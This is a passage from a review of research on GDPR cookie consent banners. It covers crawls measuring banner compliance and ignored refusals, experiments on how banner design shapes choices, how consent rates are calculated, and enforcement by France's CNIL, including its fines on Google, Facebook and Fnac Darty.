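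Bouhoula and colleagues came to a very different conclusion. They took a list of 97,090 websites popular in 15 countries in March 2023 and successfully crawled 85,443 of them. Their figures for existence, design and behaviour each have a different base:

- Existence: of 64,828 sites that set advertising or analytics cookies, 32.0% had no banner.
- Design: of 33,431 sites whose banner had an accept button, 56.7% had no reject button.
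- Behaviour: of 16,231 sites that did have a reject button, 65.4% still used advertising or analytics cookies after the crawler had clicked it.

Waiting made little difference, since 73.4% of sites with a banner used such cookies before the visitor had touched it.

The crawler found a banner on 48,843 sites. On 5,616 of them, or 11.5%, it found a reject button and did not detect the site ignoring a refusal. By this rough calculation, perhaps one banner in nine offered a refusal that worked. The similarity to the 11.8% from 2019 is a coincidence, because that figure did not measure cookie use.

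To find out why their results differed so much from those of Matte, Bielova and Santos, Bouhoula and colleagues looked separately at sites using the same industry framework. Among those with a reject button, 81.9% used tracking cookies after a refusal, compared with 5% in the earlier study. Their main explanation is that they counted cookies, whereas the earlier team read the consent record, which can correctly show a refusal even when the website sets the cookies anyway.

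The way online advertising works makes this mismatch likely. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), a review of research on web tracking, describes a system in which websites contact advertising companies as usual, attach a flag marking the visitor as opted out, and rely on those companies to discard the data. The review also reports that studies have consistently found tracking cookies set before visitors consent, and that many sites keep collecting data after visitors refuse.

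Popular sites were more likely to show a banner but also ignored more refusals. Among the tracking sites Bouhoula and colleagues examined, 24.4% of the most popular group lacked a banner, compared with 55.8% of the least popular group. But the most popular group ignored 70.1% of refusals, compared with 57.2% for the least popular group. Visitors who judged a site by its banner would therefore tend to trust the sites that were more likely to ignore their refusal.

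Bouhoula and colleagues blame "a combination of ignorance and malice", but a crawl can't distinguish the two. A small shop that installed a banner without connecting it to its advertising scripts looks the same from outside as a company that tracks people on purpose.

### Withdrawing consent

The GDPR also lets people withdraw consent, and says this must be as easy as giving it. Kancherla, Santos and colleagues (*Johnny Can't Revoke Consent Either*, 2025) tested this between March and June 2024 on the world's 200 most popular web domains, 158 of which opened as normal websites. A researcher had to search each site by hand because the option to withdraw appears in too many different places for software to find reliably.

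On 82 sites, about half, visitors could reach the option to withdraw consent in at most one step, usually through a link at the bottom of the page. Another 35 put the option inside a cookie or privacy policy. On 32 sites, visitors had to do something quite different to withdraw consent, such as clear their browser's cookies or, for archive.org and the World Health Organization, contact the organisation. The remaining nine offered no way to do so, though only four of those set cookies that needed consent.

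Advertising or analytics cookies often stayed in the browser after visitors withdrew consent. This happened on 69 of 120 sites that allowed withdrawal through their own pages. On most sites, the number of these cookies had not changed since the visitor clicked "Accept".

Kancherla and colleagues also examined a larger group of sites that used the industry framework or banners from OneTrust, the largest supplier. Visitors could withdraw consent on 136 of the framework sites. On 101 of these, at least one outside company was notified of the visitor's consent but not of its withdrawal, and 45 of those 101 sites notified none of the companies of the withdrawal. Some sites may have sent the notice directly between servers, which a crawl can't detect.

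The consent records were mostly right. After a refusal, only 3 of 150 framework sites had a record that showed consent. Anyone who audited only the records would have concluded that the system worked. The sample is small, and many of the world's most popular sites are not European, so these percentages may not hold for an ordinary EU shop or newspaper.

### Visual steering on compliant banners

A banner can have every button the law requires and still push people towards one of them. Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied how often this happens in *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR*. In December 2024, they used internet addresses in Paris and New York to visit 2,579 websites, some popular and some chosen at random. They sorted the banner screenshots by hand into 17 types and judged each type against the law and regulators' guidance.

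On European sites visited from Paris, 44.9% of banners were fully compliant and 25.9% were clearly not. The rest had designs on which the guidance is incomplete or divided. One is the paywall, found on 6.3% of European sites, which makes visitors pay or accept tracking. When the researchers visited from New York instead, 139 of 1,003 European sites changed or dropped their banner, although the GDPR also protects American visitors to European sites.

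The team measured steering in 894 banners that had passed. They ran screenshots through a computer vision model that predicts which parts of a picture attract attention. The model gives every pixel a score from 0 to 255, and the researchers combined these into a score for each button. They counted a banner as manipulative if the accept button scored at least 7% higher than every other button.

By this measure, 38.0% of the compliant banners steered visitors towards accepting. The reject button was the most conspicuous on only 7.6%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. An older method, which detects only highlighted buttons, flagged 27.0% of the same banners. It missed designs that rely on position or size, or that show "Reject" as a plain text link.

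The 894 banners include some from outside Europe and some shown to the New York visitor. For European sites seen from Paris, the figure was 39.9%. Combined with the 44.9% that passed, this suggests very roughly a quarter of the banners Europeans see on European sites have a compliant design without visual steering. But the model only predicts attention, and the researchers borrowed the 7% threshold from studies of other visual tasks. They did not track anyone's eyes or click the buttons to see what happened to the cookies.

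It is also debatable whether a banner that steers users towards accepting complies with the law. The British regulator has said that a banner emphasising "agree" over "reject" breaks the rules. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Denmark's regulator considers a green accept button an impermissible nudge, but that few other authorities have taken a position on colours.

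That study gives a much lower estimate of basic compliance. In August and September 2024 it crawled up to 10,000 popular websites in each of 31 European countries, 254,148 in all. The crawler waited ten seconds on each page and imitated mouse movements, because some sites don't show the banner until they detect a visitor. It found banners on 67% of sites, but only 15% of the banners met minimum requirements. The others failed mostly because they had no option to refuse.

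### Nine "newly evolved" dark patterns

In *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) argue that earlier detectors test for outdated dark patterns. They built a tool that tests for ten established patterns and nine they call "newly evolved", and ran it on 14,000 websites between January and October 2025. The table shows their results for the nine newly evolved patterns on the 838 banners they found on EU sites.

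| What the banner or site does | Share of EU banners |
|---|---|
| Does not explain in plain language what a cookie is | 99% |
| Takes more clicks to refuse than to accept | 61% |
| Makes it hard to withdraw consent | 57% |
| Does not state the purposes on the first screen | 51% |
| Sets cookies before the visitor has answered | 44% |
| Has no visible way to withdraw consent | 42% |
| Sets cookies despite a refusal | 23% |
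| Mentions data processing but gives no legal basis | 20% |
| Charges a fee for refusing | 8% |

Earlier studies had already measured several of these patterns. Nouwens and colleagues counted the extra clicks in 2019, and Bouhoula and colleagues measured cookies set before consent and after refusal. The highest figure, for banners that don't define a cookie, is the least serious because Singh and colleagues concede that the law does not always require a definition. Their findings on fees for refusing and obstacles to withdrawing consent are more useful additions.

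The 57% figure for difficult withdrawal needs correcting. It corresponds to 275 banners, which is 33% of all 838. The 57% appears to be a share of the 480 banners where withdrawal was possible, while the American and worldwide figures for the same pattern are shares of all banners.

The results for the ten older patterns are harder to believe. Singh and colleagues report that no banner highlighted the accept button or forced visitors onto a second screen to refuse. They suggest that fines have driven out some of the old designs. But only months earlier, Grossman and colleagues found highlighted buttons on about a quarter of compliant banners. The zeros also conflict with the Singh study's own finding that 61% of banners needed more clicks to refuse than to accept, because such a banner normally has either a second screen or no way to refuse. The tool probably failed to detect these patterns.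 It also found banners on only 1,960 of the 12,090 sites that loaded, including 84 on American sites, so even its more plausible figures are uncertain.

### Did companies move from open breaches to subtler steering?

Singh and colleagues say that dark patterns have "evolved into more subtle and legally ambiguous forms", and Grossman and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. For that to be true, open breaches must have become rarer and subtle steering more common.

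Breaches that a visitor can see have become rarer. Pre-ticked boxes appeared on 56.2% of the British banners from 2019, but on 1.3% of those Grossman and colleagues saw on European sites five years later. The samples differ, but hardly enough to explain such a large drop.

Reject buttons have also become more common, though the figures vary. *Accept All*, a study of Greek and British sites by Kampanos and Shahandashti (2021), cites an early count by Utz and colleagues in which 3.2% of popular European sites offered a simple choice between accepting and refusing. Grossman and colleagues report that Kampanos and Shahandashti's own crawl found 8%.

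The best evidence comes from *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) because it followed the same websites over time. The study replayed archived pages from 30 countries and picked out 2,479 sites that had shown a banner throughout. The share of these sites offering both accept and reject rose from 2.94% in September 2018 to 30.66% in September 2024. The archives are incomplete, and in a check of 500 sites the method caught only about half the banners a person could find. These gaps affect the individual percentages more than the trend, as long as they stayed similar from year to year.

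| Data from | Websites | Banners with both accept and reject |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,000 popular EU sites (Utz and colleagues) | 3.2% |
| September 2019 | 680 UK sites using five suppliers (Nouwens and colleagues) | 12.6% |
| 2020 | Greek and UK sites (Kampanos and Shahandashti) | 8% |
| 2023 | Popular sites in 15 countries (Bouhoula and colleagues) | about 43% |
| September 2024 | Archived sites in 30 countries (Dimova and colleagues) | 31% |
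| December 2024 | EU and UK sites seen from Paris (Grossman and colleagues) | 61% |

The choice of websites and the method of detection can affect the figures as much as several years of change. The last two rows are three months apart, yet one figure is twice the other, and comparing only the rows for 2023 and September 2024 would suggest that banners were getting worse. For the same reason, the rise from 11.8% in 2019 to 15% in 2024 in the two studies led by Nouwens does not show that compliance stood still. The first study covered five suppliers in one country, while the second covered every kind of banner in 31 countries.

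There is much less evidence that steering increased. It was common from the start, when Utz and colleagues found that at least 57.4% of the banners they examined nudged people towards the less private option. Bouhoula and colleagues found unequal buttons on 67.7% of banners that offered both choices in 2023, and Grossman and colleagues found steering on 38.0% of compliant ones in 2024. These figures can't be read as a trend because Bouhoula and colleagues counted any clear difference in colour, without checking which button it favoured.

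A site can make its reject button less conspicuous than "Accept" only if its banner has one. As more sites add reject buttons, researchers can find this kind of visual steering on more sites. The number of steering banners may therefore have grown without any company becoming more manipulative.

Two findings do fit the idea that companies adapted. Among compliant banners, steering was more common on European sites (42.4%) than elsewhere (28.6%), as expected if the companies under the most legal pressure had looked for permitted ways to get consent. Paywalls have probably spread too. They appeared on 0.7% of 2,800 websites in the first study of them, 6.3% of European sites in December 2024 and 8% of European banners in 2025, although these samples also differ.

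The account of a move to subtler methods also omits breaches that visitors can't see. Setting cookies after a refusal is a plain violation, and it was common in both 2023 and 2024. The closest thing to a repeated measurement covers sites using banners from one supplier, Cookiebot. An earlier study found that 66.4% of these sites ignored refusals, and about two years later Bouhoula and colleagues found 55.2%, which may be a modest improvement.

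## How far does banner design decide what people choose?

Moving the refuse button from a banner's first screen to its second makes noticeably more people accept tracking. Recolouring a button usually has a much smaller effect. Many people give the same answer whatever the banner looks like, and it is hard to tell whether they do so from preference or habit.

Most experiments measure clicks, but a design can change what people click without changing what they understand. Valid consent also depends on that understanding, and a banner that works well should lead to clicks that closely match people's preferences.

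### Hiding the refuse button

Nouwens and colleagues followed their crawl of British websites with an experiment on 40 people in the United States, where real European banners were less likely to interfere. Each participant installed a browser extension that put an invented consent pop-up on every fourth page they opened. The eight designs varied in whether the pop-up blocked the page, whether the first screen had a "Reject all" button, and how much detail that screen offered. Participants gave 1,280 answers in total.

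Removing the reject button from the first screen raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the banner blocked the page and by 23 points when it didn't. People ignored 106 of the non-blocking banners and only 28 of the blocking ones, but blocking had no effect on which answer they gave. Detailed controls on the first screen lowered acceptance by 8.8 points if they listed purposes, 20 points if they listed companies, and 11.9 points if they listed both. The study had few participants, most of them young and university-educated, so the order of those three figures may not be reliable.

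Larger studies have found the same effect from hiding the button. For *The Effect of Design Patterns on (Present and Future) Cookie Consent Decisions*, Bielova, Litvine and colleagues (2024) sent 3,947 people in France to three invented online shops to look up details such as a product's colour. The French data protection regulator had requested the study. Participants had to answer a banner at each shop, without knowing that the study was about the banners. When the banner had two identical buttons, 17% refused or customised their settings, compared with 4% when refusing required a second screen.

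*Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) tested banners in conditions closer to everyday browsing. A browser extension replaced the banners on thousands of websites that Americans visited over a week, and applied people's choices where technically possible. In the 2026 version of the paper, hiding the reject option cut refusals by 17.8 percentage points on websites the researchers had chosen and by 9.4 points on websites people visited on their own. The 20 to 30 point increase in consent reported in *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, may therefore be too high for ordinary browsing.

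*Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 228 people in the UK gave their first impressions of eight invented news sites, each with a consent banner. Participants agreed 93.8% of the time. A preselected "Agree", a blue "Agree" button and a hidden refusal option made no detectable difference. But acceptance that high has little room to rise, so the result is weak evidence against the other studies.

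### Position, pre-ticked boxes, colour and wording

The best evidence on position comes from *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019), which varied the banner on a real German shopping website for 82,890 visitors. In the first experiment, 37.1% of visitors clicked something on a box in the lower left corner, compared with 9.6% for a strip along the bottom and 2.9% for a strip along the top. The box probably did well because it covered the text people had come to read. A small AI label that covers nothing can't get people's attention that way.

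Their second experiment compared nine banners. Some listed categories of cookies, or individual companies, with a box to tick for each. Around 30% of phone users and 10% of computer users accepted everything when the boxes were already ticked, but fewer than 0.1% did when the boxes started empty. Most people who submitted these forms left the boxes as they found them. Highlighting had a smaller effect. On a banner whose only button was "Accept", it raised the share of phone users who clicked from 39.2% to 50.8%. The third experiment varied the text. Mentioning "your data" instead of "cookies" had only a slight effect.

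Other studies mostly agree that a banner's appearance alone does little to increase acceptance. In France, highlighting "Accept" did not change how often people refused. In the American browsing study, reordering the options to favour acceptance added at most 3.8 points. *Okay whatever* (Habib, Li and colleagues, 2022) tested 12 banners on 1,109 people, and according to Bielova and colleagues, using more specific button labels, such as "necessary only", instead of general ones made no significant difference.

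Steering people towards refusal had larger effects in the French study, as the table shows. The buttons in the fifth row read "Accept to be tracked" and "Continue without being tracked". The last banner used traffic-light colours and familiar symbols such as a shield.

| Banner at the first two shops | Refused or customised at the first shop | Refused or customised a neutral banner at the third shop | Satisfied with their first choice |
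|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical buttons | 17% | 19% | 54% |
| Refusal on a second screen | 4% | 10% | 44% |
| "Accept" highlighted | 18% | little change | 55% |
| "Refuse" highlighted | 34% | 30% | 58% |
| Buttons that mention tracking | 47% | 36% | 64% |
| Traffic-light colours | 38% | 27% | 64% |

The "tracked" buttons are hardly neutral. Their wording is accurate about accepting but leaves out its possible benefits, and people who saw them were less likely to think the banner presented the choice with their interests in mind.

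### Habit, and what one banner does to the next

The third column of the table shows that banners can affect how people answer later ones. Everyone saw the same neutral banner at the third shop, but people whose first two banners hid the option to refuse were about half as likely to refuse as people who had seen only neutral banners. Seeing two banners with the "tracked" buttons first nearly doubled refusals. The session lasted about seven minutes, so Bielova and colleagues regard these results as upper limits on how far the effect persists.

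If two banners can have this effect, years of real ones presumably have a larger one. People arrive at an experiment already used to accepting, and half of those who accepted in the French study said they did so out of habit. A banner with two equal buttons therefore doesn't give researchers a neutral baseline, even though it may be the fairest design a website can offer.

Graßl and colleagues tested how firm the habit was by reversing their designs for 255 new participants. The banners preselected "Do Not Agree", coloured it blue, or hid "Agree" behind another screen. Acceptance fell to 53.2%. Preselection doubled the odds of refusing and hiding "Agree" multiplied them by two and a half, while the colour again had no effect. More than a third of participants changed their answer from one banner to another, compared with 4% in the first experiment.

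Participants don't seem to have thought much harder about their choices. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated how much they had thought about them at 27 on average, compared with 21 in the first experiment. They also misremembered 15.3% of their choices, up from 2.6%. Some may have refused while believing they had clicked "Agree" as usual. The reversed designs protected people's data better, but people seem to have refused almost as automatically as they had accepted before.

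### Who counts in a consent rate

A consent rate is the share of visitors shown a banner who accept tracking, but studies differ on whether visitors who ignore the banner count. The difference is large. Bećirović, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Senseful Consense*, report figures from a 2023 study by the analytics firm Advance Metrics. Out of every 1,000 visitors, 254 accepted all cookies, 53 rejected them all, 4 opened the settings and 680 ignored or closed the banner. (The figures leave 9 unaccounted for.) The same 1,000 people give three very different rates:

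| Method | Calculation | Consent rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count everyone who saw the banner | 254 ÷ 1,000 | 25% |
| Leave out those who ignored or closed it | 254 ÷ 311 | 82% |
| Treat ignoring or closing it as consent | 934 ÷ 1,000 | 93% |

The third method is unlawful in the EU, where silence is not consent, but most American websites do treat closing the banner as acceptance.

A frequently quoted result from Utz and colleagues has the same problem. Acceptance of all categories rose from 0.16% with unticked boxes to 83.55% with pre-ticked ones, but these percentages count only people who submitted a choice. About 4,000 visitors saw each banner, and 1,380 submitted a choice on the pre-ticked version, so roughly 29% of everyone who saw it accepted all categories. Pre-ticking still had a very large effect, but most visitors who saw the pre-ticked banner did not consent to everything.

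Acceptance rates also differ when the design is the same. On a banner with two equal buttons, about 60% of participants accepted in the experiment by Habib and colleagues, 61 to 65% in the American browsing study, 72% of those who answered on the German shopping site, and 83% in France. The samples, websites and years all differ. The French participants also had to answer before they could go on, whereas visitors to the German site could keep reading without answering.

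### Where "90%" and "3 to 10%" come from

noyb, the privacy campaign group founded by Max Schrems, wrote in 2026 that only around 3 to 10% of people want to be tracked, depending on the study, while dark patterns achieve consent rates of up to 90%. It did not name a study for either figure.

The 90% figure probably comes from Quantcast, one of the largest suppliers of consent banners, which announced in July 2018 that over 90% of users had consented. Nouwens and colleagues report this as 90% of a billion users, but the headline of the article they cite refers to a billion requests, and one person can answer many. The figure therefore describes clicks on one company's banners two months after the GDPR took effect. When Nouwens and colleagues crawled Quantcast's banners a year later, only 26% met the minimum legal conditions the researchers had set. Quantcast also had a reason to publish a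 high number, because its customers wanted consent.

The 3% matches a 2017 survey of about 300 people by the advertising technology firm PageFair, which Utz and colleagues cite as showing that about 3% were willing to accept marketing cookies. Those people were saying what they would do, before the GDPR applied. The 10% has no obvious source. The supplier Cookiebot reports a figure inside noyb's range, with 5.6% of people across 2,000 websites accepting everything on forms where the boxes started empty. But those people had to tick the boxes themselves, so the 5.6% probably understates how many would accept with one click, just as the 90% overstates how many want tracking.

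When the French survey asked about sharing data online in general, 52% said they were comfortable doing so even without knowing what the data was for, and 31% said they were not comfortable sharing it in any way. If that 31% had all refused on the neutral banner, the refusal rate would have been nearly twice the 17% that Bielova and colleagues recorded. They argue that their three designs favouring refusal, with refusal rates of 34 to 47%, brought choices closer to people's preferences. They may be right, but a matching total doesn't show that the people who refused were the ones who had wanted to. Someone can also dislike sharing data in general but not mind a shop knowing that they looked at a coffee machine.

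People's own accounts of what they do with banners are no more reliable. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 internet users by the German firm Bitkom Research, 33% said they customise their cookie settings. In the Advance Metrics data, only 0.4% of visitors opened those settings. The two groups are different people, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

### What people think the buttons do

Many people misunderstand what happens if they refuse cookies. Utz and colleagues asked visitors to the German site what they thought "Decline" would do, and 94 answered. Of these, 28 expected to lose access to the site, 17 expected parts of it to stop working, and 12 thought it would carry on as if they had accepted. Only four said explicitly that they would still have access. The respondents were volunteers and seemed fairly well informed about tracking, so the general public may well do worse.

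People also misunderstand what closing a banner does. In the American study, 52.2% of participants believed it meant rejecting cookies, although most US websites treat it as acceptance. Closing was the second most common response during ordinary browsing, so this mistake must lead to a good deal of tracking that people think they have declined.

Knowledge of cookies is patchy. In France, 61% knew that companies use them to personalise advertisements, but only 48% knew that companies may sell the data, and 15% thought cookies could listen to what they were saying. Banners don't do much to correct this, partly because few people read them. In the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues, participants said they had read the text completely in 10% of cases, skimmed it in half and not read it at all in 40%. *Cookie disclaimers* (Berens, Bohlender and colleagues, 2024) includes both dark patterns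 and a lack of transparency among the obstacles to informed consent. An honest layout would remove the dark patterns but not the lack of transparency.

### If design changes the choice, is the choice meaningless?

Graßl and colleagues conclude that many current banners do not enable meaningful choices. An appealing argument for this is that moving a button can't change what people want, so if it changes what they click, the clicks don't show what they want.

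But banner design makes a click poor evidence of a preference only for people whose answer changes with the design. In the French experiment, 4% refused or customised even when the banner hid the option to refuse, and 53% accepted even when the button said "Accept to be tracked". If no design pushed anyone in the opposite direction from the one intended, the answer depended on the design for the remaining 43%. The experiment gives no reason to think that the design decided the answer for the other 57%.

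It also gives no reason to think that they decided carefully. In the first British experiment, 96% of participants never changed their answer. But many of the second group changed theirs when the designs favoured refusal, so the first group's consistency may have come from habit rather than a considered preference.

A better reply is that some people knowingly accept tracking to save time. If refusing takes two or three clicks and a visitor cares only slightly, accepting is a sensible decision. Such visitors should refuse more often when refusing becomes quicker, so we would expect design to have an effect even if people choose deliberately. Farronato and colleagues found that people spent 7.34 seconds on an ordinary banner, and that an extra click increased this by more than half. They estimate that answering a banner on every website would cost a person about $4 a week in time, at the average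 American wage. In their study, hiding an option had a large effect, while reordering or recolouring the buttons, which adds no time, had little. People also accepted more often on familiar websites, which they would not do if they were clicking at random.

Some participants in the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues fit this description. The four who always accepted said they didn't much care about privacy, and one explanation was that they "just did it to make the window go away". Participants who always gave the same answer were also content with it afterwards. The rest were more divided. By the paper's count, 25 people gave answers that did not match their ideal settings, but 11 of them somewhat agreed that their answers did match, and another 11 disagreed to some degree.

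Saving time can't fully explain people's choices, though. In France, accepting and refusing each took one click on three of the banners (the neutral one, the one that highlighted "Refuse" and the one that mentioned tracking), yet refusals ranged from 17% to 47%. And someone who accepts because they wrongly expect "Decline" to shut them out of the website isn't making an informed choice to save time. Among the French participants, 78% of those who refused were satisfied with their choice, compared with 48% of those who accepted.

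It is therefore uncertain how many acceptances the reply applies to. Even people who say they accept out of habit are hard to classify, because the habit may have begun as a considered decision to stop spending time on banners. The legal question is easier, because the GDPR requires consent to be informed. A visitor who reads nothing about who will receive the data or why almost certainly hasn't given informed consent, even if accepting was sensible and the visitor doesn't regret it.

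## Did enforcement improve consent banners?

Enforcement got many websites to add a reject button. It did less to curb tracking that visitors can't see, and French surveys suggest that people's understanding improved only a little. Britain is the main exception on tracking. Its regulator tested the 1,000 most visited websites, wrote to those that failed and tested them again, and nearly all ended up passing. Elsewhere it is harder to separate the effect of enforcement from other things that changed banners around the same time.

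### Who enforces the cookie rules

Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its European base leads any case against it. For many large technology companies, that country is Ireland. The ePrivacy Directive, which contains the cookie rules, has no such system, so any national authority can enforce it (Newman, 2026, *EU privacy rules spur platforms' behavior changes on cookies, CNIL official says*). This allowed the CNIL, France's data protection regulator, to fine Google and Facebook without waiting for Ireland.

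Few authorities used this freedom as much as the CNIL. Dimova and colleagues found 287 cookie cases in noyb's public database of decisions. Spain had 74 and France 43, but Bulgaria, Lithuania, Slovakia and Slovenia had none. Some authorities lack the staff for long cases against rich companies. Authorities have also disagreed about what the law requires. Italy's 2021 guidance says that a visitor's first action on a site must be aimed at giving consent and "may never consist in refusing such consent", which is close to the opposite of the French position.

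Even the willing authorities were slow. The CNIL published its current guidelines in October 2020 and began enforcing them in April 2021, almost three years after the GDPR tightened the meaning of consent. Bertrand du Marais, a CNIL commissioner, told Newman that fairness requires such interim periods, so that the industry isn't caught by surprise. Individual cases can take longer. In October 2026, Norway's authority fined the advertising company Xandr over a complaint that noyb had filed in 2020.

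Enforcement may soon become more centralised. Under the Digital Omnibus, a proposal that EU legislators were still discussing in April 2026, the Irish authority would take over many of the cookie cases that other countries can now bring themselves.

### How the reject button became a requirement

In its Planet49 judgment of October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice held that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent to cookies. It also held that sites must tell visitors how long cookies last and whether third parties can read them. The case began when a consumer federation sued the organiser of a German online prize draw whose entry form had such a box.

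Pre-ticked boxes were still common on British banners just before the Planet49 judgment, but had almost disappeared from European sites five years later. The judgment probably helped, though the GDPR had already prohibited them, so some companies may just have been late in complying with it. Planet49 did not settle whether a banner needed a refuse button or where the button had to be.

In France, the CNIL required in 2020 that refusing cookies be as easy as accepting them. According to its *Evolution of practices on the Web regarding cookies* (2023), it then carried out 125 online checks and issued 94 orders to comply, in three waves during 2021. The CNIL's *Refusing cookies should be as easy as accepting them* describes the second wave, which went to about forty organisations with high-traffic websites. Soon after the September deadline, 30 had complied, four had asked for more time and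 four had not replied. The CNIL eventually closed all three waves after the sites had complied. A deadline and the threat of a fine of up to 2% of turnover were enough to make most of these organisations comply.

The campaign group noyb tried something similar without a regulator's powers. In May 2021 it wrote to more than 500 websites that used banners from the supplier OneTrust, offering them time to fix the banners before it filed formal complaints. Dimova and colleagues report that 42% of the sites had fixed their banners by August. That figure probably counts violations rather than sites, because noyb still filed 422 complaints. Among the OneTrust banners in the study's own sample, the share with a reject button rose from 33% in March 2021 to 47% in December 2022. The complaints are a likely cause, but the CNIL issued its best-known fines in the same period, and they may also have contributed.

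Between May 2021 and August 2022, 18 authorities received several hundred complaints from noyb, according to the CNIL's *EDPB adopts final report of outcome of the cookie banner task force* (2023). They set up a taskforce to agree on common answers. According to its report, published by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2023), a "vast majority" of authorities regard a banner as unlawful if any screen has a consent button but no way to refuse. A few disagreed because the directive never mentions a reject option. So more than four years after the GDPR took effect, Europe's regulators were still not unanimous about a basic feature of a fair banner. The report also carries less weight than the EDPB's formal guidance (Van Quathem, Oberschelp de Meneses and Valat, *EDPB Publishes Report of Cookie Banners Taskforce*, 2023).

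### The CNIL's large fines

The CNIL imposed eight cookie fines totalling €421 million between 2020 and 2022. Its reasons included cookies set without consent, refusal buttons that did not work, and banners that made refusing harder than accepting. The table lists its best-known cookie fines from the end of 2021 onwards.

| Date | Company | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Google | €150 million |
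| December 2021 | Facebook | €60 million |
| September 2025 | Google | €325 million |
| September 2025 | Shein's Irish subsidiary | €150 million |
| Late 2025 | American Express France | €1.5 million |
| Late 2025 | French publisher of *Vanity Fair* | €750,000 |
| October 2026 | Fnac Darty (two companies) | €7 million |

The CNIL's action against Google and Facebook changed consent banners even in countries where the French regulator had no authority. In December 2021 it fined both companies because their banners had no reject button beside the accept button, and ordered them to comply within three months. Google announced a new banner in April 2022 and introduced it across the EU. Arab News' *France closes ‘cookies’ case against Facebook* (2022) reported that the CNIL closed the Facebook case that July. Facebook's parent company also made similar changes outside France.

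But the CNIL fined Google again in 2025, even though its earlier fines against the company had reached €250 million by the end of 2022. The CNIL's *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) says that the companies it punished over trackers in 2025 could not have been unaware of the rules. A large fine seems more likely to make a company fix the defect it was fined for than to change its general approach to tracking.

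### Fnac Darty

On 6 March 2024, CNIL inspectors tested the shopping app of Fnac, a French chain that sells books and electronics, by acting as a new user. *CNIL fines Fnac €7m after its app tracked users who refused consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the app's banner said some cookies were needed to provide "the best possible recommendations" and would be set even if the user chose "Continue without accepting". After the inspectors chose that option, the app sent an outside domain an identifier for the user and details of the products they had looked at. About 37,400 people used the app each day.

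The companies did not dispute these facts, but argued that they had not needed consent because the recommendations were part of the service. *La CNIL se penche sur FNAC/Darty* (2026), by the privacy group P·U·R·R, describes the hearing on 1 October, which the group attended. Fnac said that people who install the app are asking for the experience of its shops, and compared basic personalisation to arranging the shelves. The rapporteur, who presents the case against the company, replied that a shop can suggest a charger to someone looking at phones without knowing anything about them. Recommendations based on earlier purchases, however, need personal data.

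Fnac also said it had left out the consent request to spare users "consent fatigue". The committee hearing the case observed that Fnac's turnover had risen even though it had dropped the tool at the end of 2024.

The rapporteur proposed a €10 million fine, with no order and no publicity, because the breach was over. On 22 October, the committee instead fined the parent company €6 million and Fnac Direct, which runs the app, €1 million, according to the CNIL's *Cookies and mobile application*. It held that neither recommending products nor training the recommendation algorithm was strictly necessary for a service the user had requested. It also made the decision public and gave the companies a month to show that their new tool asks for consent where the law requires it, or face a penalty of €10,000 a day.

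Fnac's banner described the tracker accurately, but that did not help the company, because the cookie rules require permission as well as information. The banner may have been new, since noyb said in its September 2023 complaint that the app started sharing data as soon as it opened and gave users no choice. If noyb was right, Fnac added a refusal option during the following six months without connecting it to the tracker, and the app would have looked more compliant while its tracking stayed the same.

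The fine came three years after noyb's complaint, and the tracker kept running for more than a year of that time. P·U·R·R says that in early 2026, while this case was still open, it also obtained a formal order against Fnac over other unlawful cookies.

### Small fines in bulk

Since 2022 the CNIL has had a faster, simplified procedure for cases that raise no difficult legal questions. The chair or another member of the sanctions committee decides alone. The fine cannot exceed €20,000, and the CNIL is not allowed to name the organisation.

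The CNIL announced in November 2026 that it had imposed 38 simplified sanctions between June and October, 23 of them after complaints. They covered cookies, data security, unsolicited marketing and failure to cooperate, so only some concerned banners. *CNIL's Fast-Track Fines*, a summary by the compliance company Cookie Gate, puts the year's total at 61. It also mentions fines of €302,800 without making clear which cases they cover. The average is about €5,000 if they cover all 61 cases, or about €8,000 if they cover only the latest 38.

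In 2025, the CNIL issued 67 of its 83 sanctions through its simplified procedure, but the fines on Google and Shein made up 98% of the €487 million it imposed. Large cases also get the headlines. The simplified procedure lets the CNIL sanction ticket sellers and telemarketing companies whose cases would never justify a three-year investigation.

Small fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone. If a shop earns €1,000 a year from tracking people without permission and has a 1% chance each year of receiving the maximum simplified fine of €20,000, its expected fine is €200 a year, so ignoring the rules is profitable. The CNIL would have to fine one such shop in twenty each year for the expected fine to match the earnings. Anonymity weakens the deterrent further, because competitors can't see who was punished or for what. The procedure can still make the organisations it reaches fix their sites,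 and it lets the CNIL act on simple complaints that might otherwise wait behind bigger cases.

### Did French websites change because of the fines?

Dimova and colleagues provide the most direct test of timing, using archived web pages. In France, they detected no clear rise in reject buttons after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020, or when the grace period ended in March 2021. The rise came after the fines on Google and Facebook at the end of 2021. By March 2022, 16% more of the French sites had a reject option, and another 22% followed by September. Some sites may have reacted to the fines, and others to Google's announcement that it would redesign its banner.

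This is good evidence of a change in France in early 2022, but the CNIL had also sent its third wave of compliance orders in December 2021. The study can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the orders or noyb's campaign. One of its authors works at the CNIL, though not all the findings favor the regulator, since the data suggest that its guidance achieved little until it imposed penalties.

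Across 23 countries, those with more cookie cases had more banners with reject buttons. The correlation was 0.42, so the number of cases accounts for about 18% of the variation between countries (0.42² ≈ 0.18). Whether a country had published any guidance correlated more strongly with reject buttons, at 0.62, and accounts for about 38% of the variation. Guidance therefore looks more important than enforcement across Europe, but less important within France.

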